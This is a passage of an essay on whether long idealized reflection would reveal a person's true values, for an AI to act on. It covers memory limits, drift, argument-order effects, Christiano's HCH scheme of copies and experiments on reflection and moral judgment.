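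According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), Deutsch confuses universality in theory with performance in practice. Two computers can both be universal even though one is too slow, or has too little memory, to do anything useful. This is a good objection to the claim that all actual people are equally intelligent. It is weaker when applied to a person with unlimited time and paper, because that idealization removes the shortages it depends on.

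Another of Deutsch's claims is more damaging to his case. He guesses that a scientist could install a fully human mind in an ape by making intricate changes to its neurons. The ape's brain, then, has nearly all the hardware it needs, yet the ape will never think about quantum computing, because it doesn't have the right program and can't write one. So humans must be special because of their program, and facts about hardware can't show that this program has no gaps. The history of science is some evidence that the program can go a very long way, but it doesn't show that every idea is within reach.

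### What nobody can imagine

People might not notice such a gap. The physicist David Wolpert (2022) asks what anyone can find out about things humans can't even conceive. In an essay excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, he suspects his dog can't imagine that its metal food can comes from processed rocks, or that machines make the slowly lengthening white lines in the sky. The dog isn't frustrated by this, as far as anyone can tell, since it doesn't know there is anything to explain.

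Dennett thinks language frees people from the limits a dog faces, but Wolpert thinks language is itself very limited. Since people ultimately formulate mathematics in language, he asks whether human mathematics is deeply limited too. People can produce infinitely many sentences, but those sentences could still leave some ideas out, just as the infinitely many even numbers include no odd ones.

Examples can't settle the matter, because any idea a person offers as unimaginable is one she has already imagined, at least well enough to mention it. A list of human discoveries doesn't refute Wolpert either, because it could include everything people can conceive and still omit ideas they can't. His suggestion is easy to believe but almost impossible to test, so it is hard to say how much weight it deserves. He considers two ways past such a limit, both of which would require a different mind rather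 than just more human thought: contact with an alien intelligence, and the construction of a "hyper-computer" that could investigate what its makers can't comprehend.

Wolpert's dog is still a useful warning about how reflection might end. After many thousands of years, a patient person might stop meeting new considerations and conclude that she had thought of everything. But she would conclude the same thing if the only considerations left were ones she couldn't conceive of.

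### How people learned to count chances

People can acquire new concepts without their brains having to change. The psychologist Susan Carey calls one way of doing this *bootstrapping*, and her best-known example is counting. Young children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" without knowing what most of the words mean. Over many months they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Usually before they turn five, they notice that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one more object. They can then understand "seven" as well, although they can't recognize seven objects at a glance. On Carey's account, children first memorize the words as placeholders, then give them meaning by comparing the list with objects.

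Fodor argued that no one could learn a basic concept by forming and testing guesses, because forming the right guess would already require the concept. In this case, a child who notices the pattern must already have some idea of "one more". Philosophers and psychologists still argue about whether bootstrapping creates a new concept or combines old ones. The distinction may not matter much for a person trying to work out what she values, as long as she ends up able to think something she couldn't before.

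Adults did something similar in the history of probability. People gambled for thousands of years without a general way to calculate chances. They didn't know, for example, how to divide the pot when two players had to abandon a game. Suppose the first to win six rounds takes everything, and they stop when one has won five and the other three. In 1494, Luca Pacioli published a rule that divides the pot in proportion to the rounds already won, here 5 to 3. In 1556, Niccolò Tartaglia pointed out that if a long game stopped after one round, this rule would give the whole pot to the winner of that round. He doubted that mathematics could settle the question.

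Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved it in an exchange of letters in 1654. Fermat counted the ways the game could continue. In the example, the leader needs one more win and the other player needs three, so three more rounds would certainly decide the game. If the players are evenly matched, those rounds can go in 2³ = 8 equally likely ways. The trailing player takes the pot in only one of them, by winning all three rounds, so the fair division is 7 to 1. The method works partly because it counts all eight ways, including those with rounds that nobody would bother to play because the leader would already have won.

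Pacioli could count to eight, and he already had fractions and the notion of a fair share, but he applied these to the rounds the players had won instead of to what might happen next. Mathematicians took 160 years to get from his rule to Fermat's, which a teenager can now learn in an afternoon. So probability was hard to discover but never beyond human reach. It still isn't fully intuitive, though. Boudry and colleagues note that even physics students find probabilistic thinking difficult.

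### One thinker or a whole culture?

McGinn thinks it would be dogmatic to claim that present-day humans can know everything, and asks the reader to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons. But the comparison seems to weaken his case, because a Cro-Magnon child who grew up today could presumably study physics. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and reported that humans could never understand curved space-time, because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has not changed significantly since then.

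But it took a culture tens of thousands of years to make that possible. This history shows that a human brain can hold ideas that would once have seemed hopelessly beyond it, but not that one person, left alone for 40,000 years, would have found them.

In the case of probability, a single person might have managed it. Tartaglia's objection and Fermat's method each needed only one mind, so a Pacioli who lived until 1654 could have thought of both. But the real Pacioli lived for more than twenty years after he published his rule, and other people found what was wrong with it. Someone satisfied with an answer has little reason to look at it again, while a newcomer who never accepted it may see the flaw at once. Pascal also got the problem from a gambler. Alone with a library, he might have been able to solve it but never have thought to try.

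A long-lived person who starts today can at least use everything other people have already found, if her idealization includes books. History is therefore good evidence that she could understand many ideas nobody has had yet, but weaker evidence that she would come up with them herself.

### New ideas about what is good

In *The Unimagined Good*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues that people discover new kinds of good action as well as choosing among familiar ones. One of his examples is "turn the other cheek". He thinks that people before then had never thought of it, rather than having considered and rejected it. They could imagine taking revenge, showing grudging restraint or simply submitting, but turning the other cheek was different from all three. Nielsen calls such an idea a "moral primitive", because people can build other moral ideas from it.

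His other main example is Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop who in 379 gave the first known outright condemnation of slavery. The philosopher Seneca had urged masters to treat slaves humanely, but he hadn't questioned slavery itself. Gregory argued that God made human beings in his own image, so anyone who claims to own a person sets himself above God. Almost everyone ignored him, and by Nielsen's account nobody took up the idea again for more than twelve centuries.

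Nielsen treats Gregory's view as a new moral primitive, but Gregory's congregation may not have lacked any concept. They already believed that God had made people in his image, and they knew what slavery was. Gregory could equally have been applying that old belief to slavery, which everyone else had exempted from it. A *missing moral concept* is one that a person doesn't have and so can't take into account. A concept is *hard to apply* when she has it but doesn't see, or doesn't accept, what it implies for a particular case.

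Kidney donation is a clearer example of the second difficulty, difficulty in application. In 2003, Zell Kravinsky read that a donor had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying from the operation. He reasoned that if he kept a kidney that would save someone's life, he was valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's, and he gave one away. Nielsen understands this argument and admits that he has no good reply, but he hasn't donated. He isn't missing any concept, but he can't tell whether he fears the operation because of his objections or objects because he is afraid. Extra time might well help someone in his position, who could use it to compare similar cases, check the medical facts and try to separate reasons from fears.

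A person who lacks a concept first needs something to make her think of it. Nielsen finds that moral pioneers often had long and close contact with a particular problem. Gregory's sister Macrina had persuaded their mother's household to live with its servants and slaves as equals. Joyce Roush, a nurse who in 1999 became one of the first Americans to give a kidney to a stranger, had been present at more than a thousand deaths. The philosopher Simone Weil left a teaching job for the assembly line because she thought she could understand certain kinds of suffering only from the inside. New technology can also raise moral questions that nobody had reason to ask before. Roush, for example, volunteered after hearing about an easier kind of surgery.

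Nielsen chose these cases himself, and he says he is dissatisfied with his account of how moral discovery works. But if he is even roughly right, a person who spends a million years alone in a library could apply the values she has but would have trouble discovering new ones. She would have plenty of moral theory, which he thinks contributes less often, but no contact with the people whose problems might surprise her. Greater cognitive ability wouldn't obviously supply that contact either. A new moral idea also isn't necessarily an improvement. Nielsen counts Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature as a terrible example of moral imagination.

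All of Nielsen's examples are ideas that humans managed to think of, so they can't show whether there are values humans can't grasp. McGinn's blind man suggests what such a value might be like. He can learn that other people love sunsets, believe them, and vote to protect the view. But he can't love sunsets for the reason they do, because that reason depends on an experience that more years of thought wouldn't give him.

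## What would happen to a person, or a team of copies, reflecting for millions of years?

Speed-only idealization lets a person's beliefs change over a million years but keeps her abilities fixed. That is hard to arrange, because learning, forgetting and habit can change how someone thinks as well as what she believes. A lawyer who has spent thirty years looking for weak points in other people's arguments hears a new argument differently from a student, even without any direct intervention on her brain. A million years is more than 30,000 times as long as her career.

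Suppose the person is forty when she starts. By the end, her first forty years, including her childhood and friendships, would make up 0.004% of her life. If an AI then asked her what she values, she would answer almost entirely from her experience of reflecting.

### How much could she remember?

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates how much information a normal adult has learned and kept. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains one of the methods. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then answered questions minutes or days later. Many questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory would help. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers often compared people who had seen the material with people who hadn't. Landauer divided the amount people remembered by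 the time they had spent on it, and got about two bits per second for every kind of material. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Over a lifetime, that comes to roughly 10⁹ bits.

If the patient person never slept and kept up Landauer's rate of learning, after a million years (about 3.16 × 10¹³ seconds) she would have learned about 6.3 × 10¹³ bits, some 60,000 times what he thinks an adult remembers.

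Landauer measured how much people do remember, not how much they could, so his estimate doesn't imply that her memory would overflow 60,000 times. He made this distinction in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). Estimates of capacity usually start from synapses, the connections between brain cells, and are much higher.

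Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, examined pairs of synapses that joined the same two cells in rat brains. Both synapses in each pair had the same history of signals, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them. The two were nearly identical in size. From this, the researchers calculated that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, enough to store 4.7 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits for each spine, the small bump on a brain cell where a synapse usually sits.

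Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to get an upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits on the brain's memory. They estimate that people take in about 10 bits per second, somewhat more than Landauer's estimate. For example, one memory champion learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, and another learned the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. The table shows how long a person would take to fill memories of different sizes at the two estimated rates.

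| Storage available | Time to fill at 2 bits per second | Time to fill at 10 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² bits | 16,000 years | 3,200 years |
| 10¹³ bits | 160,000 years | 32,000 years |
| 5 × 10¹⁴ bits | 7.9 million years | 1.6 million years |

On the most generous estimate, a million years of learning would fit. But Zheng and Meister call their upper bound a vast overestimate, because it assumes that every possible combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. They also point out that the brain has about 10,000 times more capacity than a lifetime of learning needs, so it can store things very inefficiently. If it uses 1,000 bits of capacity for every bit it keeps, even the largest memory in the table would be full after about 7,900 years at Landauer's rate.

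Landauer speculates that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have much more memory capacity than they use. If he is right, a person who gradually used up the spare capacity would become less inventive even before she ran out of room to learn. Her reflection would then reduce one of the abilities that speed-only idealization was supposed to hold fixed.

She will also forget. In the nineteenth century, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) recounts that he forgot quickly at first and then more and more slowly. His longest delay was a month, and nobody has data on delays of several centuries.

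In a simple model of forgetting, if she learned two bits per second and each memory lasted fifty years on average, her store would level off at about 3 × 10⁹ bits and never fill up. After a million years, she would mostly remember the last century or two. The model underestimates how long old memories last, since forgetting slows down as memories age, but the result would be similar unless a large share of her memories lasted for many thousands of years.

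She could keep a diary, but at one page a day she would have 365 million pages after a million years, and reading them at two minutes a page would take almost 1,400 years without a break. She would forget the early volumes before she got to the late ones. In practice she would rely on summaries, and eventually on summaries of summaries, all written by earlier selves who had to guess which reasons she would still want.

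### Old minds

Besides memory, the mind's fixed capacity is a reason to doubt that a very long life would be a good way to think. Vinge claims that a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. In Wired's interview *Singular Visionary* (2010), he says there is "just not enough depth in humans to take advantage of 10,000 years."

Vinge has no data for these figures, and they don't agree very well. He also thinks that his imprisoned fast thinker would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 years of her own time, much longer than he thinks it takes to become a tape loop. By either figure, she would be finished long before a million years had passed. An AI could act on the conclusions of someone who kept repeating herself, since they would at least be stable, but it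 couldn't tell whether she had settled the question or had only run out of new thoughts.

The economist Robin Hanson argues for a similar view on different grounds in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future society of brain emulations. An emulation doesn't have a body that wears out, but Hanson expects its mind to become less flexible as it gains experience. He compares the mind to a large computer program. After years of changes, every part of the program depends on many others, and programmers often find it easier to start again than to change it further. He therefore expects old emulations to lose their jobs to younger ones.

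Someone who is only reflecting may need flexibility even more than the workers Hanson writes about, although they have to keep up with a changing economy and she has no competitors. If she has built 50,000 years of further conclusions on one early view about fairness, she will find it very hard to give that view up, even if someone shows her a good reason to.

### When the order of the arguments matters

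A person may also end up with different values depending on the order in which she considers the same arguments. Yudkowsky has raised this as a problem for defining a person's values by the arguments that would persuade her.

An ideal reasoner wouldn't have this problem in simple cases. Suppose someone starts out undecided about whether it is permissible to eat meat. She hears two arguments in favour, each of which multiplies the odds by four, and two against, each of which divides the odds by five. The odds end up at (4 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.64, or a probability of 39%, whatever order she hears them in.

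Now suppose she stops listening as soon as she is 90% sure either way, as busy people often do.

| Order of arguments | Probability that it is permissible, after each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For, for | 80%, 94% | She stops, convinced that it is permissible |
| Against, against | 17%, 4% | She stops, convinced that it isn't |
| For, against, for, against | 80%, 44%, 76%, 39% | She remains undecided |

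Four arguments can come in 24 orders. In this example, 4 of the orders convince her that eating meat is permissible, 4 convince her that it isn't, and 16 leave her undecided. Another million years wouldn't change this if she never reopened the question.

She could avoid this trap with a notepad and a rule that she must hear everything before she decides, and a mind that could weigh all four arguments at once would avoid it too. But an early argument can also change how she judges the later ones. If a clever book convinces her in her first year that gut reactions to particular cases count for nothing, she will dismiss every later argument that relies on them, including the ones that might have shown her what was wrong with the book. It isn't clear that more time would undo this, and greater ability might just make her better at defending the view she started with.

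Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could consider many possible orderings, give each some weight, and act only where the results strongly agree. In the meat example they don't, so the AI would leave the matter alone. This seems sensible, but it means path dependence reduces the guidance that ideal reflection gives. If the answers to most of the important questions depended on the ordering, an AI that followed this rule would rarely act.

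### Limits that keep people safe

A natural way to protect long reflection is to let people's own preferences govern it. For instance, most people want to avoid brainwashing, so an AI that respected their wishes about how to deliberate would keep brainwashers away from them.

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, worries that human deliberation may be safe only because of the constraints people live under. He imagines someone who wants to make himself 100% certain that God exists before thinking any further. Because the man has no way to do this to his own brain, he keeps deliberating and eventually realizes that total certainty was a bad idea. He would never have realized this if he had been able to make himself certain. Dai also quotes another member of his online community, who had learned about updatelessness, the idea that an agent should stick to the policy it would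 have chosen before it saw its evidence. This person resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that there had been no way to make the commitment binding.

Both examples involve changing one's own mind directly, so they are most worrying for a person who can alter herself. Someone with only a library and a notepad can't make herself certain of something just by deciding to. But speed-only idealization removes other constraints too. An ordinary person with a strange new theory still has to go to work, and she has friends who will question it. She will also eventually die, and the next generation can ignore her theory. A person reflecting for a million years in perfect safety has none of these checks, and nobody knows which of them human judgement depends on.

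### A person with a very powerful computer

In 2012, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a hypothetical AI whose goals would be whatever a particular person would decide on if she had a safe place to think, an enormously powerful computer, and as much time as she wanted. Nobody would have to put her in that situation, because the AI would act on its best guess about what she would conclude, and could improve that guess as it learned more about her.

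The computer makes a great difference because she wouldn't have to do all the thinking herself. She could use it to test theories, build research tools, or simulate other people for company and criticism. Given enough time, she could presumably build a more capable mind, so the proposal gives her more than extra time to think. She would still have to deal with ageing, drift and boredom herself.

Christiano later became more interested in having actual people deliberate in the real world while AI systems protect them. To detect when something went wrong, he suggested that each person regularly, perhaps every hour, look at who she had become and estimate how much of what she cared about had been lost in the change. She would lose almost nothing in a normal hour of learning, but nearly everything in an hour when somebody drugged or manipulated her. The final score would be the product of the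 fractions that survived each hour, so no number of good hours could make up for one disastrous one. Christiano thinks this way of combining the estimates has a lot of problems, but he finds the direction promising.

Tiny losses compound over long periods. A million years contains about 8.8 billion hours. If she lost a billionth of what she still cared about every hour, far too little for anyone to notice, only about 0.016% would remain at the end. To keep 99%, she could lose no more than roughly a trillionth per hour. This assumes that the losses never cancel out and that she never recovers anything, which may be too pessimistic. Still, even an hourly check that caught every sudden change could easily miss losses this gradual.

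### Many short reflections

If a person drifts because she thinks for too long, she could think for a short time and then hand over to a fresh copy of herself. Hanson expects emulations to do this routinely. In his book, a worker who needs a small job done makes a copy of herself to do it, and the copy then ends or retires.

Christiano's scheme for organizing such copies into a team is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person has, say, an hour to answer a question. She may send smaller questions to copies of herself, who each have an hour and may send still smaller questions to further copies.

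Suppose a woman is deciding whether to forgive her brother for a debt he never repaid. She might ask one copy of herself what forgiveness involves, another whether he could have repaid the money, and a third whether she would regret cutting him off. The third copy might ask other copies how people usually feel about family quarrels after ten years. Each copy reports back to whoever asked it, and the original combines the answers she receives.

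Such a team grows very quickly. If each person asks ten questions and the tree has ten layers below the original, it contains

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10¹⁰ = 11,111,111,111 people.

At an hour each, the copies do nearly 1.3 million years of thinking in total, although each ages only an hour. A single person couldn't explore so many lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that people can follow only one strand of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

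The team could also test whether its conclusions depend on the order in which it hears the arguments. Four arguments can be arranged in 24 orders, so 24 copies could each hear a different one and then compare conclusions. Ten arguments have about 3.6 million orders, which would take 414 years of combined thinking at an hour per order. Twenty arguments have too many orders for any team of this size to try, but a few thousand chosen at random would probably show whether the order made much difference.

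### Can a large enough team think anything?

Yudkowsky doubts that many ordinary thinkers together would equal an exceptional one. He thinks that people who split hard thinking into pieces and share the pieces as messages may lose whatever made the thinking work. Bostrom's example of a building full of literary hacks who together can't write Proust's novel illustrates the same difficulty.

Christiano accepts that organization can't make up for a lack of ability below some level, but he considers it plausible that humans are above that level. He thinks the team could reach an idea by slow search rather than the way a genius would, if it had some means of recognizing a good idea when it found one.

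*Towards formalizing universality* treats it as an open question whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is of a kind humans fundamentally can't understand. It makes the question more precise by testing the team against a computer program. The team passes if it is better informed than the program about everything the program could reasonably be said to believe.

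"Better informed" can't mean that the team is closer to the truth on every single point, since even someone who learns a true fact will sometimes become more wrong about something else. Christiano instead asks whom an onlooker would trust. Write 𝔼 for the onlooker's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the team's and 𝔼² for the program's. The team *dominates* the program, in the onlooker's eyes, if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

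for every bounded quantity X and every reasonably simple fact Φ about what the two believe. For example, if the onlooker learns that the team expects 70 mm of rain and the program expects 40 mm, she should still expect about 70 mm. The program's opinion gives her no reason to move, because she thinks the team has already taken into account everything the program knows.

No fixed team could pass this test against every program, because programs can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets the team grow with the program it must match. He hopes the team would need to be only slightly more powerful than the program, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine with a modest slowdown.

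The test is hardest when the program contains a rule that works for reasons nobody on the team understands. Christiano imagines a program that has searched through many rules and kept the ones that fit past data, including the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The team may never have had this hunch, but if they can see the same data, they can work out how well the rule predicts it.

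Suppose the rule gives a 90% chance of being right about each of Bob's last 20 statements, it was right about 18 of them, and guessing would have had a 50% chance each time. The data favour the rule over guessing by a factor of

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) ÷ 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,600.

If the team initially gave the rule only a 1% chance of being true and thought guessing was the only alternative, it should now think the chance is about 94%. It should be more cautious if it knows the program tried thousands of rules before finding this one. The team can then use the rule, and follow the program's deductions from it, without anyone having had the insight.

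Other programs would be harder to match. One such program might predict what happens in a room by simulating every atom in it, including those of a person named Alice. The simulation would contain much information about Alice's plans, but nobody could read them off a list of atoms. The team would have to search for what Christiano calls "bridging" hypotheses, which connect facts about atoms to facts about people. He thinks a team might find these, but he doesn't show that it always could.

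Counting successes also works only for rules the team can check against past cases, such as the rule about Bob, so it wouldn't help with a rule about which lives are worth living.

### A relay of programmers

Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide thinking into small pieces, tested something like a line of fresh copies with programmers. Each worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then handed it to someone who hadn't seen it before and had only the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. Some of the teams solved their puzzles, so people can make progress on a problem even when none of them works on it for more than ten minutes.

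The method probably works better for programming than it would for reflection. Code serves as unusually good notes, because a newcomer can run it and see what it does even if she doesn't follow the reasoning behind it. The puzzles also had definite answers, so the teams could find out whether they had succeeded. Someone who takes over a half-finished line of thought about whether to forgive a brother can't test it that way. The programmers were also different people with different training, while identical copies would find one another's notes easier to read but would all tend to miss the same things.

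### What the copies lose

A team of short-lived copies has advantages over one person who thinks for a million years. Every copy starts rested, at the same age and with the same values, so none tires, grows old, fills up her memory or drifts very far. If one copy becomes obsessed with a bad theory, the others haven't spent 50,000 years building on it.

The team can still drift, because its notes change even if its members don't. Christiano expects that in a large enough group of people, ideas would compete and spread by a kind of natural selection. An idea that copies find exciting and easy to write down would get into more notes, whether or not it was true. Every new copy would be as vulnerable to it as the last, so repetition wouldn't correct the error, just as redoing a calculation doesn't help someone who has misunderstood a rule.

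Christiano thinks that if people could receive arbitrarily complicated messages, some would probably lead them to behave badly. He would therefore restrict each copy to a range of inputs small enough that she could respond sensibly to all of them, and even then he thinks the team might need further protection.

He acknowledges that the restriction, which keeps the copies safe, can also make the team less able than the person who was copied. People can use some of their knowledge and skills only when they have a lot of material in front of them. An experienced doctor may sense from a patient's whole history that something is wrong, even though no single page would have worried her. She couldn't use that skill if she saw only one page at a time.

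Even without the restriction, not much can pass from one copy to another. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading English, 28 to 45 bits per second, correspond to roughly 20,000 to 32,000 words an hour at one bit per letter and five letters per word. If the person at the top of the tree spent her whole hour reading, everything she learned from 1.3 million years of thinking would have to fit into about a third of a novel. That is enough for many questions, since a proof, a medical recommendation or a list of pros and cons is much shorter. But if she needs to know what it was like to live with an idea for a year, a summary may leave out what would have changed her mind.

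The copies also can't learn anything that takes longer than an hour. Steve Faloon needed more than 230 hours of practice to remember 79 digits, and children take many months to understand counting. A copy who began to develop a new concept would run out of time, and her successor would start again with the original's concepts and whatever she could pick up from the notes. If an insight requires one person to hold all the parts of a problem in mind at once, and she can do that only after years of becoming familiar with them, a billion copies working for an hour each might never reach it.

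An hour is an arbitrary choice, though. If each copy had ten years, she could master a new field and write better notes for the next copy. She would also change about as much as people usually do in ten years, which most people are willing to accept. With a century each, the copies could learn still more, but Hanson's worry about inflexible minds would begin to apply. Nobody knows what length would be best, and it may depend on the question. If an idea takes 500 years of continuous immersion to grasp, a team whose members all stop sooner could not grasp it unless one of them found a way to teach it faster.

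## Do more time and more ability change people's moral conclusions?

If long reflection didn't change people's moral views, an AI could skip the idealization and act on what people think now. Psychologists have tested whether thinking changes moral judgements by giving people extra minutes, hurrying or distracting them, and comparing people who differ in training or reflectiveness. AI researchers have recently run similar tests on language models.

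### What moral reflection involves

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to press her father, who keeps falling, to move into a care home. She has to predict what will happen if he moves and if he stays, keep her decision consistent with her principles, imagine what each life would be like for him, and weigh his safety against his independence. More time and more ability probably don't help equally with all four tasks.

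More time would improve her predictions, because she could look up how often people fall again, visit several homes and talk to his doctor. Greater ability might help her see how his eyesight, his medicines and the stairs combine to make a fall more likely.

Extra time most clearly helps a person make her moral judgements consistent, because she can compare them one by one. With 200 judgements, she would have 19,900 pairs to compare. At five minutes a pair, that would take about 1,660 hours, or less than a year of full-time work. Some conflicts appear only among three judgements, as when she ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Checking all 1,313,400 sets of three at the same rate would take about twelve and a half years without a break. A more able thinker might notice the same conflicts much sooner. But neither of them could tell from a conflict alone which judgement to give up.

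How well she can imagine her father's life probably depends more on contact with him than on thinking time or ability. She might learn more from a week in his house than from a year of thinking about his life, much as Nielsen's moral pioneers learned from long contact with a problem.

More time or more ability could also lead her to give his independence more weight, but she would have no obvious way to check whether the new weight was better than the old one.

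Most experiments on moral judgement state the consequences in the question and ask for a quick verdict. They therefore provide little evidence about how well people predict consequences, which is where extra time may help most.

### Two minutes with an argument

The psychologists Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether people need time to take in a good moral argument. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a report in Czech by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, describes the experiment. The 142 participants, from a Harvard study pool, read a story about an adult brother and sister who have consensual sex, written to leave few harmful consequences. They then read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The argument's strength affected people who had time to think but not those who answered immediately. The effect was small (partial η² = 0.04;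 the combination of time and argument strength explained about 4% of the variation that other factors didn't).

Herec and colleagues repeated the experiment with 347 students in Brno, who either answered at once or waited two minutes. Students rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable):

| When students answered | Average after weak argument | Average after strong argument | Difference |
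|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| After two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The strong argument made almost no difference, and waiting didn't increase its effect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports this replication and a second one with 717 students. In the second, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was again no larger for students who had time to think.

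Herec and colleagues suggest that the Harvard participants may have been more liberal, and so more open to the argument. About a third of the Brno students chose the lowest possible rating, a view that is hard to argue someone out of in two minutes. They also suggest that the Harvard participants had greater cognitive ability, and that the Brno students couldn't reflect well enough to change their minds. If so, extra time would help only people above some level of ability, much as extra time on the SAT didn't help the lowest scorers. But nobody measured the students' ability, and the original result may have been a fluke, because it came from four groups of only about 35 people each.

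### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Professional philosophers have had years to think about moral problems, so *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person. The other was to push a hiker into its path or, for half of the participants, to drop someone onto the track through a trapdoor.

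The order of the cases affected people's ratings, which is a small, measurable example of path dependence. People who saw the switch case first rated it 3.2 on average, while those who had just read about pushing or dropping someone rated it 4.2 (*d* = 0.62). Philosophers were no less affected than other academics.

The researchers asked half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much.

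Reflection did make people more likely to see a moral difference between the cases. In the group that received no special instructions, 54% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 39% in the group told to reflect. But reflection didn't make people's answers depend any less on which case they read first.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average. When the description mentioned how many would "be saved," 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When it described the same outcomes by how many would "die," 79% did. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Reflection didn't reduce the effect for either group.

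This might not be a mistake if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200." Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, partly because people's answers to a second such problem shifted towards their answers to the first, even though its wording still used "saved" or "die." They also found that the effects were no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, although some of those groups were small.

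An extra minute of thinking is a weak test of what a patient person could do. She could write down her answers, reconsider the same cases a year later in the opposite order, and ask why any answers had changed. The philosophers never saw their own inconsistencies during the experiment. Their years of training are more worrying, because they had time to learn about exactly these problems and still weren't protected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that feedback and social support might reduce bias better than private reflection.

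### Hurrying and distracting people

Many other experiments have used trolley-like cases to test a theory associated with Greene. As Patil (2021) describes it, people have a quick, emotional system that favours obeying moral rules, and a slower, deliberative one that favours the best overall outcome. On this theory, more thinking should make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save five.

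*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies changed how much time people had by hurrying them or making them wait. Others temporarily reduced people's available working memory by having them memorize a pattern of dots or a string of characters while they made moral judgments. Others tired people out or told them to think carefully.

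The conditions that favoured deliberation moved judgements towards the best overall outcome by an average of only 0.06 standard deviations, which could have been chance (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Rehren found signs that small studies were less likely to be published when their results contradicted the theory. One correction for this reduced the estimated effect to −0.02.

Individual experiments have had mixed results. Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, found that people under time pressure approved fewer sacrifices for the greater good. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports a much larger experiment, in which people under time pressure approved 48.6% of such sacrifices and people who had to wait approved 45.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity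 in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences.

Reflection could change many people's minds even if its average effect is near zero. If it led 20% of people to approve a sacrifice they would otherwise have rejected, and another 20% to reject one they would have approved, the average wouldn't move, although 40% had changed their conclusions. Most of the experiments compare separate groups, so they would miss this. But they do count against the idea that brief reflection pushes people in general towards one moral theory.

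### Are abler people's moral views different?

Researchers often measure reflectiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few simple maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In a typical puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* links higher scores to more selective moral condemnation. The researchers asked people whether various acts were wrong regardless of what society thinks. Some of the acts harm others, such as fraud and theft, while others break a convention without harming others, such as wearing pyjamas to work or having consensual sex with an adult sibling. The researchers expected reflective people to judge only the harmful acts wrong in this sense.

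It is hard to tell whether time or ability explains such a result. A person may solve the bat-and-ball puzzle because she is good at maths or because she takes a moment to check her first answer. Reflective people may also have different educations or politics, which could affect their views directly. Experiments can avoid this problem by making people more reflective, as another of Paxton's studies did by giving people the puzzles before the dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat results from the Paxton paper. In one, people who saw the puzzles first were no more willing to sacrifice one person for several.

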